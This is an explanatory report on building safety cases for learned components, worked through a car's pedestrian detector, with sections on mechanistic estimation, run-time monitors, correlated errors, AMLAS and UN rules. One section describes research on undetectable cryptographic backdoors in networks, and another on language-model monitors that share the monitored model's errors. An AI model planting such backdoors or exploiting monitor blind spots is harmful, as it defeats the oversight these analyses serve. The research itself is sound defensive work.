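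A mechanistic estimator may run the network on some inputs but may not assume that they represent the rest. Suppose the only argument we have gives an estimated average output of 0, and we then run the network on 100 of its 2^*n* possible inputs and get 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. The mechanistic estimate should be 100/2^*n*, because nothing in the argument connects those 100 inputs with the others.

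The conjecture as stated so far has a loophole, since the explanation could simply contain the answer. The Center therefore requires the estimator to answer many randomly chosen questions about the same network. For the pedestrian detector, these might be its miss rates at random combinations of distance and sun angle. A more practical version of the conjecture adds that a program can build the explanation during training, in about the time training takes. The explanation could be as unreadable as the network, so people would have to rely on the estimator rather than their own understanding.

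The main argument for the conjecture is that large coincidences have reasons. Suppose a simple estimate is that a circuit outputs 1 in 50% of cases, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. If the gap is too large to be chance, something in the circuit must cause it, and an explanation could include that cause.

Eric Neyman of the Center has stated this idea more precisely as the computational no-coincidence conjecture. If a reversible circuit with 15 input bits and 15 output bits behaved randomly, about 32 of the 1,024 inputs that end in five zeros would give outputs that also end in five zeros. The chance that none would is less than 1 in 100 trillion. The conjecture is that whenever a circuit of any size has the equivalent property, that no such input exists, there is a short explanation that a fast program can check, and that the program would accept no explanation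 for 99% of random circuits.

The evidence for matching sampling so far comes mostly from random problems. Besides the work on random networks, the Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports competitive methods for random logic puzzles and several other problems. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition yet, so nobody can settle the conjecture in general. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues acknowledge that the conjecture is bold. It would mean, for example, that we could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

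### Behaviour that inspection cannot find

Someone can deliberately hide a behaviour in a network so that it is practically impossible to find. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to plant a backdoor using digital signatures. The network behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can run the network but not inspect it cannot find such an input in a practical amount of time. For certain simple kinds of network, they also showed that even someone with all the weights could not tell a backdoored network from a clean one.

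*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center, studies a related game. An attacker changes what a function does on one secret, randomly chosen input, and a defender must recognise that input when it arrives. An efficient defence exists for any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently from examples but, under certain cryptographic assumptions, not for logic circuits in general.

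These results are consistent with the matching sampling principle, which is about averages. A valid signature would almost never appear by chance, so an estimated failure rate near zero would be correct. But the holder of the key could still make the network fail at will. A low failure rate over the operational profile therefore does not protect against sabotage. A car maker that trains its own detector has an advantage over one that buys a detector, because an explanation built during training could record how a backdoor got in.

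Estimation can be hard even when nobody is hiding anything. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied how to estimate the average product of several correlated, normally distributed quantities. They wanted an estimator whose errors are uncorrelated with a few simple predictors, and proved that computing even a basic version exactly is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. Computing an approximate version is feasible under some conditions.

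### What would have to scale

A safety case for the pedestrian detector could use a mechanistic estimate only if the method worked on trained networks far larger than those tested so far. The method would also need a mathematical description of the inputs. Bell-curve noise has one, but for street scenes the maker has only recordings. A generator network could supply the description, as in the proofs about vehicle images, but the maker would again have to show that real pedestrians affect the detector in the same way as generated ones.

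The maker would also need evidence that the estimate is accurate, because the estimate comes without a guarantee. The maker could estimate the miss rate in, say, 200 situations where the detector misses between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 people, and compare these estimates with the rates measured in ordinary tests. Good agreement would justify some trust in estimates of rarer misses, but it would not rule out a connection between neurons that matters only in the rarest cases.

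Ordinary tests can already support the overall requirement, so the maker has little need for such a method there. It would be most useful for targets like one failure in a billion hours, or for situations too rare to test often.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Alignment Research Center's plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Training could lower the estimate by exploiting the estimator's errors instead of making the model safer, so the plan calls for an estimator that stays accurate even when the model is trained to lower its estimates. Nobody has yet built one for a trained network of practical size.

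## Limiting harm at run time when the prediction may be wrong

The evidence so far leaves some doubt about what the pedestrian detector will do in the next encounter. A car maker can therefore argue in the safety case that the car will stay within safe limits whatever the network does, instead of arguing that the network will act correctly. Much of the argument then concerns a run-time monitor, which can be simple enough for engineers to write and verify by conventional methods.

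### One cycle of a monitored car

Suppose the learned system proposes an action ten times a second, such as staying at 50 kilometres an hour. Each time, the monitor calculates where that action would put the car a tenth of a second later. It then checks whether the car would still be inside the safe envelope, the set of states from which the fallback can prevent a collision. If so, the car carries out the action. Otherwise, the monitor rejects it and the fallback brakes hard.

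Assume that the brakes take half a second to act and then slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, and that the maker wants 2 metres to spare. At a speed of *v* metres per second, the car needs a clear distance of

*d* = 0.5*v* + *v*²/(2 × 6) + 2

At 50 kilometres an hour, *v* is 13.9, so *d* is 6.9 + 16.1 + 2, or about 25 metres. The car covers 1.4 metres in one cycle. If a person is standing 27 metres ahead, keeping the same speed leaves 25.6 metres, and the monitor allows it. If the person is 26 metres ahead, keeping the same speed would leave only 24.6 metres, so the car brakes.

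If the car starts inside the envelope and the monitor allows only actions that keep it there, the car can always stop in time. This holds even if the network proposes actions at random, so nobody has to understand its weights. But it depends on the assumptions about the world. If wet leaves reduce braking to 4 metres per second squared, a car that reacts 26 metres from a person reaches them at about 23 kilometres an hour. If someone steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead, the car is immediately outside the envelope and hits them at about 45 kilometres an hour.

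The monitor also needs a measurement of the distance to the person. Measurements of this kind are easier to get in some systems than in others. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system supplies the position and a conventional guidance system can take over, so the check uses no machine learning. A car has no equally simple instrument for finding pedestrians.

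### Guarding the network or assuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that engineers should place little trust in learned components. Testing alone cannot show very low failure rates, so engineers also need to know how a component works and how it fails, and they don't know this for a neural network. They should therefore treat the network as an untrusted black box, check it from outside, and add layers of protection so that no single failure causes an accident. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the safe use of AI, as opposed to safe AI. They consider it intractable to align an opaque model's goals with what people want. They want regulators to look at the deployed system and its use, and to encourage or require external monitoring where the risk is high.

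In their longer report, they call this the dependability perspective and contrast it with a trustworthiness perspective, which holds that careful training, analysis and testing can justify confidence in the network itself. Developers who take the second view identify the hazards, write requirements, and assemble training data that covers both. One argument for this view is that a simple monitor reacts late and harshly, while learned perception could recognise danger earlier and slow the car gently.

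*The missing link* (2021) sets out part of a safety case for a car's perception component. The case limits the rate of each harmful misperception under each condition. Harm usually takes a sequence of wrong frames. For example, repeated errors in locating an oncoming vehicle can produce a wrong speed estimate and lead to a dangerous left turn. The case therefore needs a formula that links errors in single frames to harmful sequences, and the formula can differ between conditions. Harm might require a detector to miss a person in five frames in a row. If the detector misses the person in 1 frame in 100, the chance of missing them in any given five frames is 1 in 10 billion when the misses are independent, but 1 in 100 when rain on the lens causes all five together.

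Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both perspectives have merit and that real systems fall between them. That seems right for the pedestrian detector. Checking a braking distance takes one line of arithmetic, but if the distance comes from learned perception, the maker still needs evidence about that perception.

### Multiplying a failure rate by a doubt

If a main system and its backup each fail on 1 demand in 1,000, they will both fail on the same demand 1 time in a million only if their failures are independent. Experiments with separately written programs have shown that engineers cannot assume independence, because some demands are harder than others. When one program fails, the demand is more likely to be a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

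In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) derive a product of probabilities that is easier to defend. They pair a complex channel, which will sometimes fail, with a channel so simple that it may be perfect, meaning it never fails. Either channel can make the system safe. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where the main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and the backup is hard-wired.

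Let *p*A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and *p*B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. So

probability of system failure ≤ *p*A × *p*B

If the complex channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and the simple one has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system's chance of failing on a demand is at most 1 in 100,000. That limit is an average over, say, 100 equally likely versions of the simple channel, 99 of them perfect. The system never fails with a perfect version, and fails on up to 1 demand in 1,000 with the imperfect one. But the maker builds only one version. If it is the imperfect one, every car in the fleet has the same defect, and the true failure rate may be 1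 in 1,000.

The product assumes that, given the true values of *p*A and *p*B, a failure of the complex channel on one demand is independent of whether the simple channel is imperfect. This is far more plausible than assuming that the two channels fail independently, because perfection does not vary with how hard a demand is. But assessors don't know the true values, and a single doubt can affect their estimates of both. For example, the engineers may have misunderstood what the system had to do and built the mistake into both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability for common causes. They suggest 1 in 100,000, which raises the total to 2 in 100,000. Better channels then help very little. If *p*A and *p*B were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just above 1 in 100,000.

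In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) relax perfection to "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so low that the channel will probably never fail in service. A nuclear protection system might face 100 demands in 50 years, so a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 gives it a 99% chance of never failing. A thousand cars that each meet ten pedestrians a day would face 36.5 million demands in ten years. For the same 99% chance of no failures across the fleet, their monitor could fail on no more than about 3 demands in 10 billion.

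Even a perfect monitor checks only the property its designers chose. The rule "brake if the radar shows an object within 25 metres" may be simple enough to verify, but a radar echo is an imperfect sign of a person. Littlewood and Rushby point out that this kind of mismatch varies from one demand to the next, so assessors have to treat it as a failure rate and cannot cover it with a claim that the monitor is perfect.

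American Airlines Flight 903 illustrates the problem. In 1997, a monitor on the aircraft, working as its designers had specified, treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as faulty data and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main instruments for a while. The data were correct, because the aircraft was stalling and rolling that fast.

### Errors that networks share

If the monitor gets its distance measurements from the same camera and network as the main system, it will let the car drive towards anyone the network has missed. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of several proposed safety layers that check a car's planned movements. A second network may help, but how much depends on how often both networks fail together.

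Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...*, give a simple formula. If two networks each fail with a small probability *p*, and their failures have correlation *ρ*, both fail with a probability of about

*p*² + *ρp*

The correlation is 0 for unrelated failures and 1 if the networks always fail together. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss 1 person in 100. With no correlation, both miss the same person 1 time in 10,000. A correlation of 0.01 doubles that rate. A correlation of 0.6 raises it to about 60 in 10,000, so the second detector catches fewer than half of the people the first one misses.

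Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.6 between small image classifiers, even when the two networks had different designs and training data. Using different data reduced the correlation somewhat, but using different designs made almost no difference. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. They also calculated that proving the correlation is low enough takes roughly as many tests as testing the whole system directly.

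A more recent experiment is closer to the pedestrian detector. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran standard object detectors on images from a driving simulator and counted both missed objects and false detections as errors. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the highest proportion of shared errors that independent detectors with the same average error rate would produce.

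| Pair of detectors | Both wrong | Highest share if independent |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n (same family) | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% |

Here, detectors with different designs did share fewer errors. With five different models, all five were wrong in 4.4% of cases, compared with 19.4% for YOLOv8n alone. No voting method could correct these cases. Five independent detectors that were each wrong a fifth of the time would all be wrong in only about 0.03% of cases. Running one model on five cameras, mounted within 60 centimetres of the centre, helped less, with all five outputs wrong in 9.7% of cases.

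Language models share errors too, which matters when one model monitors another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. A model that grades another will therefore sometimes accept a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake.

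Reading the models' internal activity does not avoid this problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested probes on different language models and found that a second probe exposed only a third to two-fifths of the better probe's mistakes. Choosing models from different families barely helped.

Using different kinds of sensor offers more protection, because radar can still measure distance when direct sunlight blinds a camera. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes faults that this arrangement does not protect against. Software can freeze or delay the data before the car combines them, and a calibration fault can shift the positions of objects while every sensor still appears to work normally.

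The method of combining sensors can also fail. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman walking with a bicycle. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the timeline Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce. The system kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never determined her path.

### False alarms and harms without an envelope

A monitor that brakes at every doubtful sensor reading may cause a rear-end collision. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) proposes adding a learned safety layer between the main system and the emergency brake. Suppose the main system classifies an object as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The emergency brake would stop the car abruptly at the last moment, but a safety layer that detects only an unidentified obstacle could change lanes earlier. For this layer, the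 safety case has to show only that it makes emergency braking rare enough to tolerate, not that it prevents every collision.

An envelope is useful only if engineers can define the harm and the system has a safe state it can enter. Stopping is usually safe for a car, but it is not possible for an aircraft in flight. Even a stopped car can block an ambulance, and San Francisco has reported dozens of cases in which robotaxis interfered with emergency services.

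When a language model writes letters or does research, people often can't say in advance what counts as a correct result, though they may recognise a bad one. Conventional software can check some outputs, for example by proving that a generated program meets its specification, but it can't check advice this way. An accurate answer can also be harmful if it tells someone how to make a weapon. The checker for such systems is usually another model, which may share the first model's errors.

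### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some monitors check the input instead of the proposed action. They are meant to detect images unlike those used in training, so that the car can slow down before the network makes a mistake. Such a monitor scores each image and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold.

The simplest score is the network's confidence in its own answer. Other methods measure how far the network's internal activity is from its usual range. Suppose one measure of that activity averages 10 on training images, with a standard deviation of 2. If a new image gives a value of 17, that is 3.5 standard deviations above the average, so a monitor with a threshold of 3 standard deviations would raise an alarm.

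Confidence does not reliably reveal some of the worst errors. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted images by how confident two networks were. The correlation between the networks' errors was close to 1 for the most confident eighth of images, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 for the least confident. The most confident group probably contained few errors, but neither a confidence alarm nor a second network would catch a confident mistake that both networks make.

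A stricter threshold misses fewer unfamiliar images but raises more false alarms. In benchmarks, researchers often set it so that 95% of familiar images pass, then report how many unfamiliar ones also pass. With a camera that takes 30 frames a second, that setting would produce 90 false alarms a minute if the car reacted to every flagged frame.

Even a much better monitor could raise too many false alarms to be practical. Suppose it raises a false alarm in 1% of familiar encounters and misses 10% of unfamiliar ones, and 1 encounter in 1,000 is unfamiliar. In 10,000 encounters, it would catch nine of the ten unfamiliar ones and slow the car needlessly about 100 times. If the pedestrian detector failed in the one encounter the monitor missed, that failure alone would reach the requirement's limit of 1 in 10,000.

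Such rates depend on which unfamiliar images the testers chose. A monitor that flags photographs of fish may still accept a person in an unusual costume, and nobody can draw a random sample of the unfamiliar scenes a car will encounter. Detecting unfamiliar images is also different from detecting errors, since a network can handle a strange image correctly and miss someone in an ordinary one. The safety case therefore needs to justify the monitor separately. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide argument templates for this, which divide a safety monitor into guards for the environment and for the system's health and behaviour. The templates also list defeaters, which are specific reasons why the argument for the monitor might be wrong. The Tesla crashes in poor visibility show that such a monitor can fail in practice.

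### Narrowing the operating conditions

The maker can also restrict where and how the car drives. At 30 kilometres an hour, the braking formula gives 12 metres instead of 25, so the detector has to find people only at close range, where they look larger. If someone steps out 10 metres ahead, a car travelling at 30 can just stop in time, but one travelling at 50 would hit them at about 45 kilometres an hour. A shuttle bus on its own fenced track may not need sophisticated perception.

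Bloomfield and Rushby propose "micro-ODDs", very narrow operational design domains that each have their own emergency system. One might cover only forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour, for which they think engineers could strongly assure a simple radar-based brake. Another could cover city traffic. A selector would switch between the emergency systems to avoid false alarms. It would probably need machine learning, but they expect its task to be simple enough to justify.

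Every restriction makes the car less useful, and it protects people only if the car detects when the conditions for driving itself no longer hold. The detector in the earlier example misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000, always in low sun, where it misses 2%. The maker could bar the car from driving itself in low sun. If the car recognises low sun in 95% of the encounters where it occurs, and the other 5% are typical, the overall miss rate falls to about 1 in 200,000. But the glare that makes the detector miss a pedestrian may also keep the car from recognising low sun. The 2% that the detector misses could all fall within the 5% that the car fails to recognise, in which case the restriction would prevent no misses.

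## Combining the evidence in a safety case for a regulator

To get its car approved, a maker has to combine its tests, proofs, explanations and monitors into one argument that a regulator can examine. Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for doing this with learned components. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages, which run alongside development. Engineers set the scope of the claim, turn the car's safety requirements into requirements on the network, justify the data, train the network, verify it and install it in the car. Each stage has a template of claims with blanks to fill in, and engineers may have to return to an earlier stage if they find a problem in a later one.

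The top claim in AMLAS is that the component satisfies its safety requirements in a defined environment. This assumes that the engineers responsible for the whole car chose the right requirements, so even a flawless AMLAS case for the detector can't show that the car is safe. Paterson and colleagues say that developers must combine AMLAS with guidance for the whole system.

### The published stop-sign example

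ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies it to a network that finds traffic signs. The analysis starts with the number of stop signs the car is allowed to miss per 1,000 miles, then divides it by the number the car will meet over that distance to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign.

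The camera takes many frames of each sign, so engineers also consider the frame rate, the brakes and the software that decides when to stop. They then require the network to detect stop signs correctly in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres. Paterson and colleagues, who use the same example, add that the network must report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. It must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

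At 50 kilometres an hour and 30 frames a second, the car records about 170 frames of a sign over 80 metres, and the 95% requirement allows about nine misses. If the network misses the first nine frames, it detects the sign only about 4 metres later. But if engineers average over all signs, a network that detects 19 signs in every frame and never detects the twentieth also scores 95%. For the pedestrian detector, the maker should therefore count missed people as well as missed frames.

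Hawkins then replaces the three requirements with one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This standard score for object detectors runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed objects, false detections and errors in position. Engineers must still show that a network scoring 0.90 meets all three original requirements. A score of 0.90 would not be enough for the pedestrian detector, because a network could reach it and still miss far more than 1 person in 10,000.

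The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads, covering 43 classes of sign, for a car that will drive in Britain. Engineers remove signs that Britain doesn't use, merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs. They also need images of every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign. The levels listed for these six conditions give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 1,728 combinations. If all were viable and every class needed all of them, there would be an average of only 0.7 images for each combination in each class. Hawkins fills gaps with synthetic images, so part of the evidence depends on how accurately software reproduces conditions such as rain.

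People who took no part in development then assemble a separate set of images for verification, including especially difficult ones, such as partly hidden signs in fog and poor light. The chosen network stays above 0.90 until artificial haze reaches a level of 0.5. Someone has to judge what thickness of real fog that level corresponds to and whether the car will meet thicker fog. If it will, engineers can collect more data or restrict the car to lighter fog.

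AMLAS deliberately over-represents difficult cases in verification, so the maker of the pedestrian detector would also need randomly drawn encounters, or a way to weight the difficult ones, to support a claimed miss rate.

### One argument for the pedestrian detector

The top claim is that the detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000 within its operational design domain. The main evidence is a run of 30,000 encounters without a miss. But that evidence alone doesn't establish the claim for the whole domain, because the encounters might all have happened at noon.

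In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing safety cases, every step between claims should be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are. Any judgement then has to be stated as a separate claim. Here, the maker would have to add claims that the encounters are independent and represent real use, that reviewers noticed every miss, and that the car runs the network the engineers tested. A regulator can challenge each of these separately.

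In this method, reviewers also search for defeaters, which are reasons a step might be wrong. The table gives one defeater for each step in the detector's case, with a possible answer.

| Step | Basis | Defeater | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A miss rate below 1 in 10,000 is low enough for this car | Judgement | False reports could cause rear-end collisions | Set separate limits for false reports and position errors |
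| The test encounters represent real use | Judgement | The test cars rarely drove in low sun | Compare the sample with a year of driving logs and collect what is missing |
| Reviewers noticed every miss | Judgement | Some people are barely visible in the recordings | Have a second team label the encounters using radar data |
| A detector that fails the requirement had at most a 5% chance of passing | Deductive, if the tests are independent | Many encounters come from the same crossing | Count linked encounters as one test |
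| The detector reports the person in this frame at every brightness within a stated range | Deductive, by machine-checked proof | The verifier assumed exact arithmetic | Include rounding in the proof and control how the car calculates |
| The detector responds to bodies and not to road markings | Judgement, from experiments on the network | Another internal feature may respond to markings | Test with a dummy on an unmarked track |
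| The car runs the tested network | Deductive, if the files and arithmetic are identical | The car's chip stores the weights less precisely | Repeat the tests on the car's own computer |
| Future use will resemble the tested use | Judgement | The maker starts selling to commuters who drive into the sun | Track the mix of conditions and restrict the car if it changes |

The proof about brightness and the experiment on road markings give a reviewer reasons to expect good results in situations that few of the random tests covered, but they don't support the number in the top claim. The maker could add a second claim about those situations, with its own limits.

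Every answer in the table can have defeaters too. For instance, radar might miss the same person as the camera. At some point reviewers have to judge that the remaining doubts are too small to change the decision. The maker has an incentive to list defeaters it can easily answer, so people outside the development team should look for defeaters as well.

Some defeaters appear only after release. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, whose developers had used AMLAS. During deployment, it emerged that the tool could correctly find cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard nobody had identified at the design stage. This discovery led to a review of the original hazard analysis.

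### How doubts add up

If a conclusion needs several claims to be true, the doubt about it is at most the sum of the doubts about those claims. Suppose an assessor is 98% confident in each of five claims: that the encounters represent use, that reviewers noticed every miss, that the tests were independent, that the car runs the tested network, and that use won't change. The assessor can then be at least 90% confident that all five are true, even if the doubts are related. If the doubts are unrelated, the figure is 90.4%, so assuming independence raises it very little.

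The assessor may also doubt the miss rate even if all five claims are true. If the tests and prior evidence together leave a 5% doubt about it, overall confidence in the requirement is at least 85%. To raise that minimum above 94%, the average doubt per claim would have to fall from 2% to below 0.2%.

Being 85% confident in a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 is very different from expecting 1 miss in 10,000. If the assessor can say nothing about the other 15%, the detector might miss everyone in those cases. A weaker claim held with more confidence limits this risk. If the assessor is also 99.99% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100, the worst-case expected number of misses in 10,000 encounters is

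10,000 × (0.85 × 0.0001 + 0.1499 × 0.01 + 0.0001 × 1) ≈ 17

If the assessor could support a weaker limit of 1 in 1,000 with the same 99.99% confidence, the result would fall to about 3. So a maker may gain more by ruling out a very bad detector than by slightly raising confidence in its main claim.

### Two checks on the same recordings

Separate lines of evidence can raise confidence in a claim, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the detector meets its requirement, and the maker checks it in two ways. A good detector always passes, while a bad one has a 5% chance of passing each check, unless the recordings leave out the situations in which it fails, in which case it always passes. The assessor thinks there is a 10% chance of such a gap in the recordings.

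A bad detector has a 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1, or 14.5%, chance of passing one check. Starting from even odds, the chance that a detector is bad after it passes is 0.145/(1 + 0.145), or 12.7%. How much a second successful check lowers that chance depends on where the recordings come from.

| Successful checks | Chance that a bad detector passes | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| One | 14.5% | 12.7% |
| Two on the same recordings | 10.2% | 9.3% |
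| Two on separate recordings | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Two on the same recordings, after cutting the chance of a gap to 1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The second check on the same recordings removes only about a quarter of the doubt. Even a thousand more such checks would leave 9.1%, because none of them could reveal the gap in the recordings. In this example, looking for such gaps reduces doubt more than collecting a second set of recordings of the same quality.

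Different pieces of evidence can depend on the same dataset in less obvious ways. A simulator may contain streets and people rebuilt from the recordings, and proofs about brightness start from recorded frames. Engineers may use the same frames to search for internal features. In Hawkins's example, some of the difficult verification images are altered versions of existing ones. Tests on those images can show how rain affects the system in familiar scenes, but not how it behaves in scenes that nobody photographed.

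### Whether safety cases and confidence scores work

Buhl and colleagues found little evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer, but one accident shows how badly they can fail. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, rather than starting from the assumption that it was unsafe. This failure is a good reason to make reviewers look for defeaters.

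The evidence for AMLAS consists mainly of examples of its use. Developers and researchers have applied it to a system that recommends sepsis treatment, a wildfire alert system and an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. In the braking study, Borg and colleagues stressed context and the need to repeat the stages as engineers learn more. Such studies show that teams can follow the method and that it raises useful questions, but they don't compare accident rates with and without it. Paterson and colleagues list unsolved problems, including how to define precise safety metrics for a network and how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds.

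Numerical confidence scores have weaker support. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed methods for calculating confidence in a whole safety argument. Proponents usually supported their methods with an example that gave a plausible result, instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study. Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could also give implausible results, and concluded that they needed more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

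The calculations above have the same limitation. The rules of probability are sound, but nobody measured the 98% or the 10%. An assessor can use such numbers to find which doubt matters most, but it would be a mistake to approve a car because it scored 91% against a threshold of 90%.

### What road regulators accept

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for self-driving cars. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two texts built on the same technical foundation. The UN Regulation is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, such as Japan, South Korea and the members of the European Union. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a non-binding template for a broader group that includes the United States, China and Canada.

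The binding regulation, No. 185, is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an estimate of about a month.

Under the template, each country decides what to adopt. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that finds it cannot incorporate the rules must explain why in writing. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of the UN discussions, reports that China is preparing a more detailed national regulation based on the draft.

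Both texts require a safety case. They also require the manufacturer to have a safety management system, which is a set of company procedures for controlling risk throughout the driving system's life. Auditors examine this management system. The manufacturer must test in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, and must show that its simulations are credible. After release, it must monitor how the cars perform and report significant safety events. Each car must carry a device that records safety-relevant data.

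The cars must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The rules don't turn this into a single number (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said they rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). The limit of 1 miss in 10,000 would therefore be the maker's own proposal, and the maker would have to argue that a careful driver does no better. This is hard because nobody routinely counts the pedestrians human drivers fail to notice.

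Authorities can run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's evidence. The European Commission has proposed guidance on choosing scenarios for these tests (also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs). The choice depends on the system, its operating conditions and the scenarios in the safety case, and assessors may also consider the case's claims. If the manufacturer claims that its detector works in low sun, an assessor could test the detector in those conditions.

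Such tests can expose a false claim but can't confirm a low failure rate. A detector that misses 1 person in 100, which is a hundred times the limit, has a 74% chance of missing no one in 30 tests. To check the rate, the authority has to examine the maker's larger set of tests and how the maker chose them.

### Uncertainty left to public roads

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets rules for approving fully automated vehicles. According to its preamble, these vehicles are so complex that manufacturers must supplement tests with documents showing that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) argues that this approval process never resolves the uncertainties about how the vehicles will behave, and that it leaves manufacturers and regulators to adjust both the technology and the rules after the vehicles are on sale.

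Eriksson identifies three changes from traditional vehicle approval. Regulators limit where and when the car may drive itself. They test the behaviour of the whole system in scenarios instead of examining how individual components work. They also rely more on road tests and on surveillance after sale, which removes the boundary between testing and use. Eriksson concludes that the result is a real-world experiment on the public.

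Makers can avoid some of this uncertainty. A maker can run 30,000 pedestrian encounters before release, so it has no good reason to leave that work to its customers. But measuring a low fatality rate takes more miles than a maker can drive beforehand. For rare harms like deaths, Eriksson's description seems right, and the new UN rules leave the same problem because they also rely on monitoring after release.

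An approval can still limit the experiment by stating in advance what would end it. Suppose a thousand cars together meet 10,000 pedestrians a day, and the authority suspends the fleet after any day with six or more misses. If misses are independent, a detector that misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrians would average one miss a day and trigger the rule by chance about once in four and a half years. A detector that misses ten times as many would have a 93% chance of triggering it on the first day.

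The rule works only if someone notices when the car misses a pedestrian. The car may record nothing unusual, particularly if the person steps back, so the maker would need radar, a second detector or human reviewers to find such encounters in the recordings. Even a perfect count would not protect the people missed on the first day, so the authority still needs a good safety case before release.

### Who must be able to check the evidence

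Eriksson builds on Jenna Burrell, who in 2016 distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithms. Companies may keep information secret, readers may lack the technical skill to understand it, and a learned model may be too complex for anyone to follow. Interpretability research addresses only the complexity. Outsiders can't check test results that a company doesn't release, even if the network is perfectly understandable.

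Dutch data on Tesla's driver-assistance system remain undisclosed, and that secrecy is at issue in a European dispute over the system. The new UN rules exclude systems that only assist a driver, so they would not settle the dispute. But they raise the same question, because a country that recognises another's approval relies on evidence that its own officials may never have examined. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether provisions on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to authorities that receive an approval from elsewhere. Britain's representative answered that they applied only to the authority that grants the approval.

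One national approval would not be enough for the pedestrian detector. In the earlier example, the detector met its requirement in a city car but failed it in a commuter's car that drove into low sun more often. If two countries differed in the same way, the detector could meet its requirement in the country that approved it and fail it in the country that accepted the approval. Officials in the second country would need the miss rate in each condition, and the number of tests behind each rate, to recalculate the total for their own roads.

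The authority that grants the approval should be able to inspect the recordings and labels, rerun the tests, and see which results the maker excluded. Otherwise it has to trust the maker's summary, and the most important defeaters may concern what the summary omits.

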